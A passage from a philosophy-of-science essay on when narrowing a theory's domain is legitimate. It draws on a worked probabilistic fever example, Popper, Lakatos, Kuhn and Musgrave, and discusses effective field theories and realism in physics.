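- **A narrowed claim.** After the drug has failed in children, the doctors claim only that the bacterium causes the fever in adults. This implies nothing about children.

In his replies to readers, Frost-Arnold excused theories that make no predictions outside their target domain, but not theories that make false ones there. This leaves open how to judge claims that have been narrowed. Logically, a narrowed claim makes no predictions about the cases it excludes, but the doctors now make no claim about children only because their earlier claim about them was false.

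If the doctors said that the bacterium causes every case, they were wrong about children, and explaining that they were only interested in adults does not change that. For the same reason, Ptolemy's theory of the moon made a false prediction about the moon's apparent width, even if an astronomer wanted only to know its position.

A failed prediction does not always refute the theory behind it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a hypothesis usually has observable consequences only in combination with other assumptions, any of which could be false. For example, the children may not have absorbed the drug. But if the doctors repeat the trial and confirm that the drug reaches the children's blood and kills the bacterium there, they have to give up the claim that the bacterium causes every case.

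### What restriction does to the evidence

Let T be the full theory, that the bacterium causes the fever in everyone. Let D be the domain of adults, and let T_D be the claim that T's consequences hold within D. Let E be the evidence that the drug fails in children. E contradicts T but not T_D.

T implies T_D, and T_D does not imply T, so

P(T) ≤ P(T_D)

whatever the evidence is. Narrowing a claim can therefore never make it less likely to be true. A pluralist who points out that T_D is still credible after the trial has not defended T, because T_D was always the safer claim.

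E can also make T_D less likely without contradicting it. Suppose that before the trial the doctors gave T a probability of 0.4. They gave 0.2 to the hypothesis that the bacterium causes the fever in adults only, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it does not cause the fever in adults at all. If it does not, they think there is still one chance in four that the drug will cure children. The probability that the drug fails in children is then

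P(E) = (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.75) = 0.5

The table gives the doctors' probabilities before the trial and after each possible result.

| | Before the trial | If the drug fails in children | If it cures them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bacterium causes the fever in everyone (T) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| It causes the fever in adults only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| It does not cause the fever in adults | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
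| **It causes the fever in adults (T_D)** | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.8** |

The failure in children reduces the probability of T to zero and the probability of T_D from 0.6 to 0.4. The doctors' confidence in T_D came mostly from thinking that the bacterium caused the fever in everyone, and they can no longer think so.

They cannot avoid this by counting only the good news. The probability of T_D before the trial has to be an average of its probabilities after the two possible results, weighted by how likely each result is:

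0.6 = (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.8)

If passing a test would raise a theory's probability, failing it must lower that probability. So a pluralist who would have counted a success outside the target domain D as support for the theory T_D has to count a failure there as evidence against it.

Sometimes evidence from outside the domain really is irrelevant to what happens inside it. Suppose the doctors knew before the trial that nearly all the children had been vaccinated against the bacterium. They would then have given T a probability of only 0.05 and the adults-only hypothesis 0.55. They would also have expected the drug to fail in children even if the bacterium was not the cause in adults, say with a probability of 0.9. After the failure, the probability of T_D is

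0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.60

which is what it was before. The doctors can now set the trial aside when they think about adults, because they know something about children that makes the two groups different. Calling adults the target domain would not have achieved this by itself.

Restricting T therefore produces a different hypothesis, T_D, but E still refutes T. It is a mistake to say "I believe T, but E is outside its domain." Someone who believes only T_D avoids this mistake, but no longer claims to know what causes the fever in children.

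### Evidence that a theory does not imply

Pluralists might reply that only a theory's own consequences can be evidence for or against it, and that a trial on children therefore cannot be evidence about T_D. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked this view of evidence in their 1991 paper "Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination", reprinted in Balashov and Rosenberg's anthology *Philosophy of Science* (2002).

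One of their examples is continental drift. According to the theory, every region of the earth has moved a long way from its former latitude and longitude. It follows that every region's climate has changed, and that its old magnetic rocks are aligned differently from the way its rocks align today. In the 1950s and 1960s geologists found a great deal of magnetic evidence of this kind. The claim about climate implies nothing about magnetism, but the magnetic evidence supported it by supporting the theory that implies it.

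T_D can gain support in the same way. If the drug had cured the children, that would have supported T, which implies T_D. The magnetic evidence shows that such indirect support is ordinary in science. A pluralist who rejected such support would have to say that the rocks gave geologists no evidence about past climates.

Laudan and Leplin call it "fundamentally sound" to think that whatever raises our confidence in a statement also raises our confidence in what it implies. This is often true, but the fever case is one exception. When the drug fails in children, the probability of the adults-only hypothesis rises from 0.2 to 0.4. That hypothesis implies T_D, but the probability of T_D falls from 0.6 to 0.4. So a pluralist might correctly say that the evidence supports a hypothesis with a boundary in it, but wrongly conclude that it also supports what the theory implies inside the boundary.

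Laudan and Leplin also argue that a theory's true consequences need not support it. They imagine a preacher who claims that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. As evidence he cites a study of 1,000 boys who had to read scripture from the age of seven, all of whom had reached puberty by sixteen. His hypothesis predicts this result, but the boys would have reached puberty by then anyway.

The same problem arises when someone restricts a theory's domain to the cases where it succeeded. Suppose a man claims to foresee how coins will land, calls twenty tosses and gets eleven right. He then says that his ability covers only those eleven. His record within that domain is perfect, but it would have been perfect however many he had got right, so it is no evidence that he can foresee anything.

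Laudan and Leplin say that astronomers and physicists used to hold a theory responsible for all the established phenomena in its field, and that a theory "could not evade this responsibility by failing to address them". Twentieth-century philosophers came to judge theories only by what they themselves imply. A theory can meet van Fraassen's standard of empirical adequacy, for example, by implying very little. Laudan and Leplin complain that, on this standard, failing to address the relevant phenomena becomes "a cheap way of protecting" a theory's success.

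This is compatible with Frost-Arnold's view that silence is no reason to reject a theory, despite the apparent conflict. A theory that covers half its field may be entirely true. But it has passed fewer tests than a rival that covers the whole field, so we may have less reason to believe it, and it is certainly less useful to anyone who wants to understand the other half.

The boundaries of a field are not always clear, though. Laudan and Leplin, for example, describe the phenomena of planetary astronomy as the positions of the planets, sun and moon. Frost-Arnold's imagined pluralist could quote this description to defend Ptolemy, since it leaves out how large those bodies look. But Geminus had included their sizes in the astronomer's subject. If the boundaries of a field depend partly on custom, they are a poor guide to which evidence bears on a theory.

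### What a realist about a restricted theory believes

T_D is weaker than T, but it may still be about unobservable things. Van Fraassen counts bacteria as unobservable because we need a microscope to detect them. A realist about T_D believes that bacteria cause the fever in adults. A constructive empiricist could accept T_D by believing only its observable consequences, such as that the drug cures adults. Both restrict the theory to the same domain, so restricting a theory does not by itself lead to anti-realism.

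Someone who believes T_D and accepts E also has to believe that adults and children differ in some way that matters to the fever. They need not know what the difference is, but the less plausible such a difference is, the less plausible their position becomes.

The fever is an easy case for the realist because the boundary separates different people. Suppose instead that the theory correctly predicts every patient's temperature chart, but laboratories find no trace of the bacterium in the patients' blood, where it should be. A pluralist says the theory was meant to explain temperatures, not blood samples. The restricted theory may still predict temperatures perfectly, but we can no longer believe that the bacterium causes them, because those same patients should have it in their blood and don't. The pluralist can therefore keep the theory only as an instrumentalist would, as a tool for predicting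 temperatures.

A theory's domain can be marked off from other things, or from other features of the same things. In the first case, the theory's account of what is going on may be true inside the domain and false outside it. In the second, evidence about one feature can refute the account of another. For example, the circles that give the moon's position in Ptolemy's theory also determine its distance, so evidence about the distance can refute the theory's account of the position. Because the word "domain" covers both kinds of boundary, a pluralist can easily defend the second kind with examples of the first.

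### Popper on saving a theory by convention

Karl Popper distinguished scientific theories from others by whether observations could refute them. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he considered an objection from conventionalists, who regard the laws of nature as our decisions about how to describe things. When a law fails a test, they can always save it by adding a special hypothesis to explain the failure away, changing the definitions of the terms, questioning the experimenter's reliability, or hoping that a cleverer theorist will remove the difficulty.

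Popper admitted that logic does not forbid any of this. He thought scientists have to decide not to do it, and he proposed rules to help them. They should accept an added hypothesis only if it makes the theory no harder to test, and preferably easier. If they change a definition, they should treat the result as a new theory and examine it from the beginning.

Popper's example of a bad way to rescue a theory was a hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether and found nothing. FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Popper said this hypothesis had no testable consequences. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later showed that it had some. Popper conceded the mistake but still thought the hypothesis less testable than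 Einstein's theory of relativity.

Domain restriction appears to break Popper's rule every time. Popper measured a theory's testability by the observations it forbids. T forbids the drug to fail in adults or in children, whereas T_D forbids only failure in adults. So T_D is never more testable than T.

Popper's rule would be too strict if it meant that scientists could never restrict a refuted theory. The doctors cannot keep T, however testable it is, because it is false, and T_D may be an important truth. But the rule does give them a reason to add to T_D, for example by claiming that a virus causes the fever in children. Finding a child with the fever but without the virus would refute the combined theory, so it may be as testable as T was. Scientists can reasonably start with a restriction that leaves a gap, but they should then look for a theory that fills it.

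Popper's rule that a modified theory counts as new also limits which past successes can be credited to it. If T made a striking prediction about children that turned out to be right, someone who now believes only T_D cannot count it as a success of T_D.

### Lakatos on barring exceptions

Imre Lakatos studied the same manoeuvre in mathematics, where it is easier to see exactly what has gone wrong. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing a formula of Leonhard Euler's about solids with flat faces. If such a solid has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

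V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the pupils find exceptions. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

One pupil, Delta, replies each time that the exception is a monster and not a genuine polyhedron, and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". Another pupil, Alpha, sarcastically suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula, to end the argument for ever. The mathematician Baltzer had seriously proposed much the same thing in 1860. The formula would then be true, but only because nobody would apply the word "polyhedron" to anything that broke it. A pluralist who defines a theory's domain as wherever the theory works is doing the same.

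In the second part of Lakatos's dialogue, a more reasonable pupil, Beta, accepts the exceptions and restricts the formula to solids without cavities or tunnels. The teacher asks about two triangular pyramids joined along an edge, which give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and Beta has to exclude those too. Real mathematicians had the same trouble. Simon Lhuilier listed the exceptions in 1812–13 and seems to have thought his list complete, but he had missed the joined pyramids, which Johann Hessel described twenty years later.

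Beta then stops adding exceptions one at a time and restricts the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The teacher compares this to an army retreating to a stronghold, and points out that there could still be exceptions among convex solids. The restriction may also exclude too much. An L-shaped block is not convex, but it obeys the formula, since 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

The teacher also complains that Beta chose the boundary without looking at the proof. The class had been discussing a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in the 1810s, which begins by removing one face of the solid and stretching the rest out flat, as if it were made of rubber. This is possible with the L-shaped block but not with the hollow cube or the picture frame, so the proof shows why those two are exceptions. Beta could therefore have drawn a better boundary by asking why the formula holds.

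Scientists have no proofs of this kind, but they often have an account of why a theory works. In the fever example, the vaccine plays the same role as Cauchy's stretching. It explains why the drug fails in children, and it suggests that the doctors should have drawn the line between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, not between children and adults.

### Kuhn on restricting Newton

Thomas Kuhn gave the most general argument against restriction. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, was replying to philosophers who denied that Einstein had shown Newton's mechanics to be wrong. They said that Newton's theory is still correct for bodies moving much more slowly than light, and that Newtonians who claimed more had gone beyond their evidence. Kuhn's reply was roughly this:

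1. If we may withdraw whatever a theory got wrong, we can save any theory that ever had some success.
2. To be sure of saving it, we have to restrict it to the phenomena that scientists have already observed, and to the precision they have already achieved.
3. Scientists who accepted this restriction could not rely on a theory anywhere new.
4. They would then never be surprised by a failure, and surprises of this kind are what lead to better theories.

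His example was the phlogiston theory. If its supporters had claimed only its successes, he wrote, nobody could ever have challenged it. Ben, one of Frost-Arnold's readers, had a similar worry about pluralism. He thought people could go on dividing theories, keeping the parts that worked and discarding the rest, until they had only a list of correct predictions.

Kuhn's argument succeeds against anyone who restricts a theory to what scientists have already tested. Like the man with the coins, such a person keeps their claims safe by making no new ones. Kuhn concluded that scientific progress requires "a commitment that runs the risk of being wrong".

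But a restricted theory can still make claims about untested cases. If we restrict Newton's theory to bodies moving much more slowly than light, it still covers every slow spacecraft that engineers have yet to build, and anyone who accepts it for all of them risks being wrong. Kuhn thought that once we begin to restrict a theory, we can hardly avoid restricting it to what we have already observed. He did not show this, and it seems false when the boundary is based on something other than which tests have been done, such as a physicist's estimate of the theory's error.

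Restricting the phlogiston theory is also not as harmless as Kuhn suggests. Nobody would have objected if its defenders had claimed only that metals have common properties and that some substances burn. But if they also claimed that metals contain phlogiston, their claim was about the same pieces of metal that Lavoisier weighed, so his evidence was relevant whether or not they wanted to explain weights.

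Kuhn's other objection is that the laws we derive from Einstein's theory for slow bodies look like Newton's but are about something different. For Newton, mass is always conserved, whereas for Einstein it can be converted into energy. This difference is a problem for realists even if the word "mass" has not changed its meaning. Burning a kilogram of coal reduces the total mass of the materials by about a third of a microgram once the heat has escaped, although nothing involved moves near the speed of light. So the claim that mass is exactly conserved is false even within the restricted domain. A realist can believe that mass is very nearly conserved there, but cannot believe everything Newton's theory implies about slow bodies.

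### How an assumption can change its role

Scientists usually restrict a theory without announcing it, by using the same words to mean less. In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (1981), Alan Musgrave, a defender of realism, described how this happens in economics. He was replying to the economist Milton Friedman's claim that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", and argued that Friedman had confused three kinds of assumption.

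A physicist who says "assume there is no air resistance" when calculating how a falling object moves could mean any of them:

- As a negligibility assumption, it means that air resistance makes no difference worth noticing. A feather that drifts slowly to the ground shows that this is false.
- As a domain assumption, it means that the calculation applies only where air resistance is absent or too weak to matter. The feather is then outside the domain, so it does not count against the calculation.
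- As a heuristic assumption, it is a way of making a start, and the physicist intends to add air resistance later. The feather does not count against the calculation at this stage either, but it will test the finished version.

Musgrave suggested that critics can push a scientist from a negligibility assumption to a domain assumption, and then to a merely heuristic one, without anyone noticing. A physicist who makes these moves starts with a claim about all falling objects, then limits it to some of them, and finally makes no claim about any real object until later work is done. If the wording stays the same, people may keep trusting the calculation as much as they did at first.

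Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, replaces heuristic assumptions with what he calls tractability assumptions, which scientists make because a problem would otherwise be impossible or hard to solve. One of his examples is Robert Solow's 1957 method of measuring how fast productivity grows. Solow assumed constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. He left out farming, partly because the assumption suited it less well than other industries. He also called the assumption "practically unavoidable", apparently because he lacked good data on costs.

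Hindriks concludes that Solow had both kinds of reason. Leaving out farming restricted the theory's domain and made the assumption more likely to be true of the remaining industries. The shortage of data gave Solow a reason to make the assumption, but no reason to believe it of any industry. A scientist who defends a restriction by saying that the problem would otherwise be too hard has explained why the theory is convenient, but has not shown that it is true within its restricted domain.

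People can also disagree about how to classify an assumption. Robert Hall, who adapted Solow's method, assumed that productivity grows at a steady rate apart from random variations. Hindriks reads this as a negligibility assumption, because Hall thought shocks to productivity had little to do with booms and recessions. Economists who think such shocks cause booms and recessions could accept the assumption, if at all, only to make the problem solvable.

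### When is a restriction legitimate?

These arguments do not show that restricting a theory is always wrong. They suggest some tests for telling a reasonable restriction from an excuse:

- **We can tell what is inside the boundary without knowing whether the theory works there.** "Adults" passes this test, and "patients whom the drug cures" does not.
- **There is a reason for the boundary apart from the failures it excludes.** The vaccine is such a reason, because the doctors could have learned about it from the children's medical records without giving anyone the drug.
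- **Scientists fixed the boundary before they had the evidence, or have tested the narrowed claim again since.** Scientists often discover where a theory fails only by trying it, so it would be unreasonable to insist that they always know in advance. But if they draw the boundary afterwards, they need new evidence from inside it.
- **The narrowed claim makes predictions inside the boundary that could still turn out to be false.** Otherwise it is open to Kuhn's objection.
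- **Nobody goes on relying on the theory outside the boundary.** Ptolemy's theory of the moon fails here, because he used the distances it implied to help calculate how far away the sun is.

A realist must also show that the theory's account of unobservable things could be true inside its target domain even though it fails outside. If the account could not be true there, the theory may still make reliable predictions, and an instrumentalist can use it for that.

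Some of the tests matter more than others. A good reason for the boundary can make up for having drawn it late, because the reason usually leads to new predictions. If the vaccine explains why the drug failed in children, the drug should cure an unvaccinated child who has the fever. The doctors did not make this prediction when they restricted their theory to adults, and they can now test it. If the drug fails in unvaccinated children as well, the vaccine was not the explanation, and the doctors have to reconsider how confident they are about adults.

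## When is a limit on a physical theory's domain justified?

Hoefer and Smeenk, in *Philosophy of the Physical Sciences*, note that every known physical law has a restricted domain. Newtonian mechanics, for example, applies to large bodies that move much more slowly than light. Physicists can often explain such a limit because a later theory covers the same cases and lets them calculate how wrong the earlier one is. Doctors who find that a drug fails in children, by contrast, may not know why.

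### The size of Newton's error

According to Newton, a body of mass m and speed v has a kinetic energy, or energy of motion, of ½mv². According to special relativity, it has

mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) = ½mv²(1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …)

where c is the speed of light. At low speeds the first correction is much larger than the rest, so Newton's figure is too low by a fraction of about ¾(v/c)².

The earth travels round the sun at 29.8 kilometres per second, which gives an error of

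¾ × (29.8 ÷ 299,792)² ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁹

or about seven parts in a billion. At a tenth of the speed of light, the error is ¾ × 0.01, or three quarters of a per cent. At half the speed of light, the true energy is 24 per cent above Newton's figure. The simple estimate gives only 19 per cent, because the later terms have begun to matter.

This restriction passes the tests for a legitimate one. It also has a numerical limit, unlike Cartwright's patches of law. That helps answer Lyons's complaint that calling a theory approximately true means admitting it is false. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is not exactly right at any speed, but as far as we know, it is simply true that the formula is within 1 per cent of the right value for everything slower than a tenth of the speed of light.

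How slow a body has to be for Newtonian mechanics to be accurate enough depends on what we want to calculate. A GPS satellite moves at about 3.9 kilometres per second, and at that speed Newtonian mechanics gives its kinetic energy very accurately. But its speed makes its clock lose about 7 microseconds a day, and a radio signal travels about 2 kilometres in 7 microseconds. Engineers who find positions from these signals have to correct for this loss and for a larger effect of gravity on the clocks.

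Accurate predictions do not show that a theory describes the right things. Newton explained the earth's orbit by a force that acts instantly across empty space, and Einstein explained it by the curvature of space and time. Their predictions for the orbit barely differ, but their accounts of gravity have little in common. A realist needs more than an estimate of the error in Newton's predictions to decide which parts of his account to keep.

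### Heisenberg's closed theories

Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought Newtonian mechanics was more than approximately true. He called a theory closed if its concepts and laws fit together so tightly that small changes cannot improve it, and his examples included Newtonian mechanics and quantum mechanics. He held that a closed theory is valid forever, wherever its concepts apply. On this view, Einstein discovered that Newton's concepts of space and time do not apply to fast-moving bodies, not that Newton's laws needed correcting.

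Paul Dirac, another founder of quantum mechanics, thought that physical theories always remain open to revision. *Open or Closed* (Bokulich 2004) describes the long, little-known debate between the two men.

Heisenberg's view that Newton's laws hold wherever Newton's concepts apply risks being empty. If the only sign that the concepts do not apply is that the laws fail, the view is no better than defining a polyhedron as whatever obeys Euler's formula. Heisenberg can avoid this problem when another theory gives an independent way to tell where the concepts stop applying, as relativity does.

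Heisenberg has more trouble with the error estimate, which is above zero for anything that moves. Even if Newton's concepts apply to the earth, his laws are still wrong about it by seven parts in a billion. Heisenberg could say that the laws are only as accurate as the fit between the concepts and the world. But then a closed theory is approximately valid, which Dirac could accept. François-Igor Pris, who prefers Heisenberg's position, argues that a theory can be closed and accurate in Heisenberg's sense while being open and approximate in Dirac's.

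Physicists have also improved Newton's theory of gravity by small changes, which Heisenberg's definition rules out.

### A limit inside the equations

Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, explains how to do this without knowing the better theory. Suppose a physicist suspects that Newton's law of gravity goes wrong close to a large mass M. She adds a series of corrections:

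acceleration = −(GM/r²)(1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + …)

Here r₀ is an unknown length, and a₁, a₂ and so on are unknown numbers that she assumes are not far from 1. When the distance r is much greater than r₀, each correction is much smaller than the one before, so she needs only the first one or two. When r is close to r₀, all the corrections matter, and she would need infinitely many measurements to find all the numbers. She can therefore tell from the equation where it will stop being useful, before anyone has done an experiment there.

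Rivat calls theories of this kind effective theories and says they have intrinsic limits. Newton's own law has only extrinsic limits, which physicists discover when a prediction fails.

The planet Mercury can supply the measurement. Its orbit slowly turns, and by the 1880s astronomers knew that it turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. If the first correction is responsible, the extra turn in each orbit, in radians, is

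πa₁r₀/p

where p is a length that depends on the size and shape of the orbit, about 55 million kilometres for Mercury. This makes a₁r₀ about 9 kilometres. The same value predicts an extra 3.8 arcseconds a century for the earth, as general relativity also does.

In general relativity, r₀ is the radius to which a mass would have to shrink to become a black hole, about 3 kilometres for the sun. An astronomer of the 1880s could therefore have worked out roughly where Newton's law breaks down without knowing that space and time are curved. But the astronomer could have inferred little from that scale about what happens there.

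### Fermi's theory of beta decay

Physicists apply the same method to quantum fields when they build effective field theories. They choose a cutoff, an energy above which they do not trust the theory, and include every interaction that their assumptions about symmetry allow. Because studying short distances takes high energies, a limit on energy is also a limit on distance.

Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, published in 1934, is a standard example. A neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, and in Fermi's theory all four particles meet at a single point. Physicists now think the neutron emits a W particle, which turns into the electron and the antineutrino. The W is so heavy that its influence extends only about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, so at low energies the four particles seem to meet at a single point.

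In units where c is 1, the W has a mass M_W of about 80.4 GeV (billions of electronvolts). The strength of the process at energy E is proportional to

1/(M_W² − E²) = (1/M_W²)(1 + (E/M_W)² + …)

Fermi's theory amounts to keeping the 1 and dropping the rest, so its error is about (E/M_W)².

| Process | Energy (GeV) | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of a neutron | 0.0013 | 3 parts in 10 billion |
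| Decay of a muon, a heavy relative of the electron | 0.106 | 2 parts in a million |
| Interaction at 10 GeV | 10 | 1.5 per cent |
| Interaction at 40 GeV | 40 | 25 per cent |

Near 80 GeV the series is useless, because there is enough energy to produce real W particles.

Before anyone had detected the W, physicists could get a rough limit from Fermi's theory alone. The constant G_F, which sets the strength of the interaction, is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV², so 1/√G_F is an energy of about 293 GeV. At several hundred GeV the theory gives probabilities greater than one, so it has to fail by then, but it fails much sooner. Putting 293 GeV into the error formula in place of M_W gives an error of 2 per cent at 40 GeV instead of 25 per cent. The estimate assumed that the unknown numbers were close to 1. Rivat similarly warns that a theory's predictions need not break down at exactly the scale where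 new physics begins.

Fermi also made a mistake that had nothing to do with high energies. His theory treated left and right alike, as physicists then thought every theory should. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues reported that radioactive cobalt emits more electrons in one direction along its axis of spin than in the other, which such a theory rules out. These electrons have energies of less than 0.001 GeV. An estimate based on M_W covers only errors from ignoring what the W does at higher energies, not errors from a false assumption about symmetry, which can matter at any energy.

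### The realist use of effective theories

Some realists think effective theories can show us which parts of current physics to believe. In *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, Williams (2017) complains that philosophers usually ask what the world would be like if a theory were true at every scale. He thinks they should ask what our world is approximately like, given that the theory works in a limited range. According to Rivat, James Fraser has defended a similar position.

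Williams recommends believing in what stays the same however physicists model the distances they know nothing about. They can test what stays the same with the renormalisation group, a method for calculating how a theory's constants must change with the cutoff to keep its low-energy predictions the same.

For example, physicists who study quarks often replace continuous space and time with a lattice of separate points. In the simplest version, a theory meant to describe one kind of particle describes sixteen. Better versions confine the effects of the fifteen unwanted kinds to terms that shrink with the lattice spacing. How the unwanted particles appear depends on the spacing and on how the physicist set up the lattice, but the behaviour of the intended particle does not. Williams therefore thinks we have good reason to believe in the intended particle and not in the others.

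He also argues that we should believe in protons and neutrons as well as the quarks inside them. Quarks never travel separately over distances much greater than 10⁻¹⁵ metres, so physicists need protons and neutrons to explain what happens on larger scales. A pluralist can welcome this, since the two descriptions do not contradict each other.

Realists badly needed a method like this, because physicists can apply it before anyone knows which parts of a theory will last.

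In his lecture *Renormalisation and Realism*, Butterfield (2026) agrees that effective theories are compatible with realism but thinks they add little to the case for it. He says that the philosophers Williams criticises never required a theory to be true at every scale, and that realism doesn't require it either. He also thinks scientists have always distinguished what they had firmly established from what they only conjectured. This seems too generous to past scientists, many of whom were confident that the ether existed. But he is right that we can be realists about insulin, his example, without appealing to the renormalisation group.

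### Ruetsche's doubts

Laura Ruetsche has been a persistent critic of this kind of realism. The renormalisation group shows that many different theories of very high energies lead to nearly the same physics at low energies. Ruetsche (2018), in *Renormalization Group Realism*, argues that this only moves the sceptic's doubt from our theory to the set of theories that physicists considered, since the true theory may not be in that set.

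*Challenges to Effective Realism* defends the realist partly by appealing to scientific evidence about which theories belong on the list. Wu's experiment gives some support to each side. Before 1957, the theories that most physicists took seriously all treated left and right alike, so the list was too short. But physicists discovered this by experiment, at energies they could easily reach, and then extended the list.

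Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, attacks a popular explanation of why our best theories are renormalisable, which means roughly that physicists can remove the infinities from their calculations by measuring a few constants. The explanation is that all other interactions fade away at low energies. Suppose the constant for such an interaction has the units of energy to the power 4 − d, where d is greater than 4. To turn it into a pure number, physicists multiply it by the cutoff, Λ, to the power d − 4. If they then lower the cutoff from a very high value, Λ_high, the number shrinks by a factor of about

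(Λ/Λ_high)^(d − 4)

Ruetsche points out that nearly all the shrinking comes from the multiplication, which physicists do for convenience. If they multiplied by a fixed energy instead, the number would not shrink in this way. She adds that Fermi's theory is a standard example of an effective theory but is not renormalisable, so the explanation seems to prove too much.

These are objections to the explanation more than to the error estimates. The ratio E/M_W compares the energy of a real process with the mass of a real particle, and it is the same whichever units or constants we choose. It also doesn't matter to a realist that Fermi's theory is not renormalisable. Its interaction does become very weak at low energies, which is why neutrons outside a nucleus last about 15 minutes on average. We notice the interaction only because nothing else makes them decay. Physicists no longer reject non-renormalisable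 theories, which Butterfield counts as an advantage of the modern approach.

In a talk the same year, *Scale invaders and the ascent of pessimism*, Ruetsche discussed the assumption that physics at one scale can be separated from physics at another. She argued that physicists should hope for "scale invaders", although these would be a problem for realists who rely on that separation.

### What is left to believe in?

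Rivat objects that a restricted theory may not leave the realist anything definite to believe in. A quantum field has a value at every point of space, however close together the points are. This is part of what makes it a field, but it is also a claim about distances far below the cutoff, where we have good reason not to trust the theory. So a realist who respects the restriction cannot believe in the field as the theory describes it.

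Rivat considers particles and fields on a lattice as alternatives, and finds problems with both. In *Still no peace on the lattice* (2025), he adds that realistic lattice theories differ too much from the continuous ones, even at low energies, to show what the continuous ones are about. More radically, he suggests that a description can be true at one scale but not at another.

Limiting a theory's domain may not require a new kind of truth. Engineers treat water as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules. A given cubic millimetre of water still has a certain density and average speed, and this is as true for a chemist as for an engineer. Similarly, a realist could read claims about quantum fields as claims about averages over regions larger than the cutoff. But we don't know what these are averages of, as we do for water. The realist therefore believes much less about a quantum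 field than the theory literally implies.

In *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, Rivat (2025) proposes that a term in physics refers to something if we can specify what it refers to within the range where the theory is accurate. "Proton" should pass this test, because physicists can specify a proton's mass and charge at energies they have thoroughly explored. Ladyman and Lorenzetti's *Effective Ontic Structural Realism* defends effective realism by treating what exists as relative to scale. That goes further than the example of water requires, since molecules still exist when an engineer has no use for them.

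### Where quantum theory and general relativity conflict

Physicists apply quantum theory to anything made of particles, and general relativity to anything that has energy. Neither theory comes with a stated limit, so both apply to the same objects. According to Einstein's equation,

curvature of spacetime = (8πG/c⁴) × energy and momentum of matter

The left-hand side of Einstein's equation has a definite value at each place and time, but according to quantum theory, the right-hand side may not. A particle can be in a superposition of two places, meaning it has no definite position until someone measures it. If a heavy ball were in such a state, we could not use the equation to work out which way its gravity pulls.

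One solution is to put the average into the equation, so that the ball attracts things towards a point halfway between the two places. In 1981 Don Page and C. D. Geilker tested this by using radioactive decays to decide where to put lead weights. If superpositions never end, the weights were in a superposition of all the arrangements, and their gravity should have been the average. Instead, a sensitive balance was attracted to the weights where the experimenters saw them. We can still use the average if measurement ends the superposition, but then the energy on the right-hand side of Einstein's equation changes abruptly in a way the equation does not allow.

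The theories also treat time differently. In ordinary quantum mechanics, time passes at the same rate whatever the particles do, but in general relativity, how fast a clock runs depends on the matter around it.

Hoefer and Smeenk say that physicists expect all current candidates for a fundamental theory to fail at the Planck scale, where quantum effects and gravity are both strong. The Planck scale is a distance of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, or an energy of about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV.

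### Gravity at low energies

Below the Planck scale, physicists can treat general relativity as an effective field theory. John Donoghue showed in 1994 how to calculate its first quantum correction, and he and his colleagues later corrected the result. The energy of two masses a distance r apart is

V = −(Gm₁m₂/r)(1 + 3G(m₁ + m₂)/(rc²) + (41/10π)Għ/(r²c³) + …)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The second term in the brackets comes from relativity, and the third from quantum theory. For two protons 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart, the quantum term is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. In the most energetic collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, at 13,600 GeV, quantum corrections to gravity should be about

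(13,600 ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁹))² ≈ 10⁻³⁰

The number 41/10π does not depend on what happens at the Planck scale, because any theory that reduces to quantum theory and general relativity at low energies must give the same number. Physicists can therefore combine the two theories in most situations they can study, and someone can consistently believe that both are very nearly right there. This makes it misleading to say simply that the theories cannot be combined. However, the quantum term is far too small to measure, so nobody has confirmed the combination by experiment.

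As we would expect of an effective theory, this one needs infinitely many constants near the Planck scale and no longer predicts anything there. It therefore cannot describe the centre of a black hole or the very beginning of the universe.

The energy of empty space is more worrying. The calculation Lyons cites, which gives far too large an answer, concerns the expansion of the universe over billions of light years, where the effective theory should work best. Physicists can make the theory agree with observation by choosing one constant to cancel the excess almost exactly, but this violates the assumption that the unknown numbers are close to 1, and nobody knows why the cancellation should occur.

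Restricting the theory to low energies does not settle what happens to a heavy ball in a superposition either, because the ball may be almost at rest. The effective theory implies that the ball's gravity is in a superposition too, and physicists have proposed experiments to test this. But even if the results match this prediction, we will still not know why measurements have definite results. Butterfield calls this problem "the elephant in the room". A limit on energy does not resolve it, because the disagreement is about what happens in situations well within the limit.

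### Realism within limits

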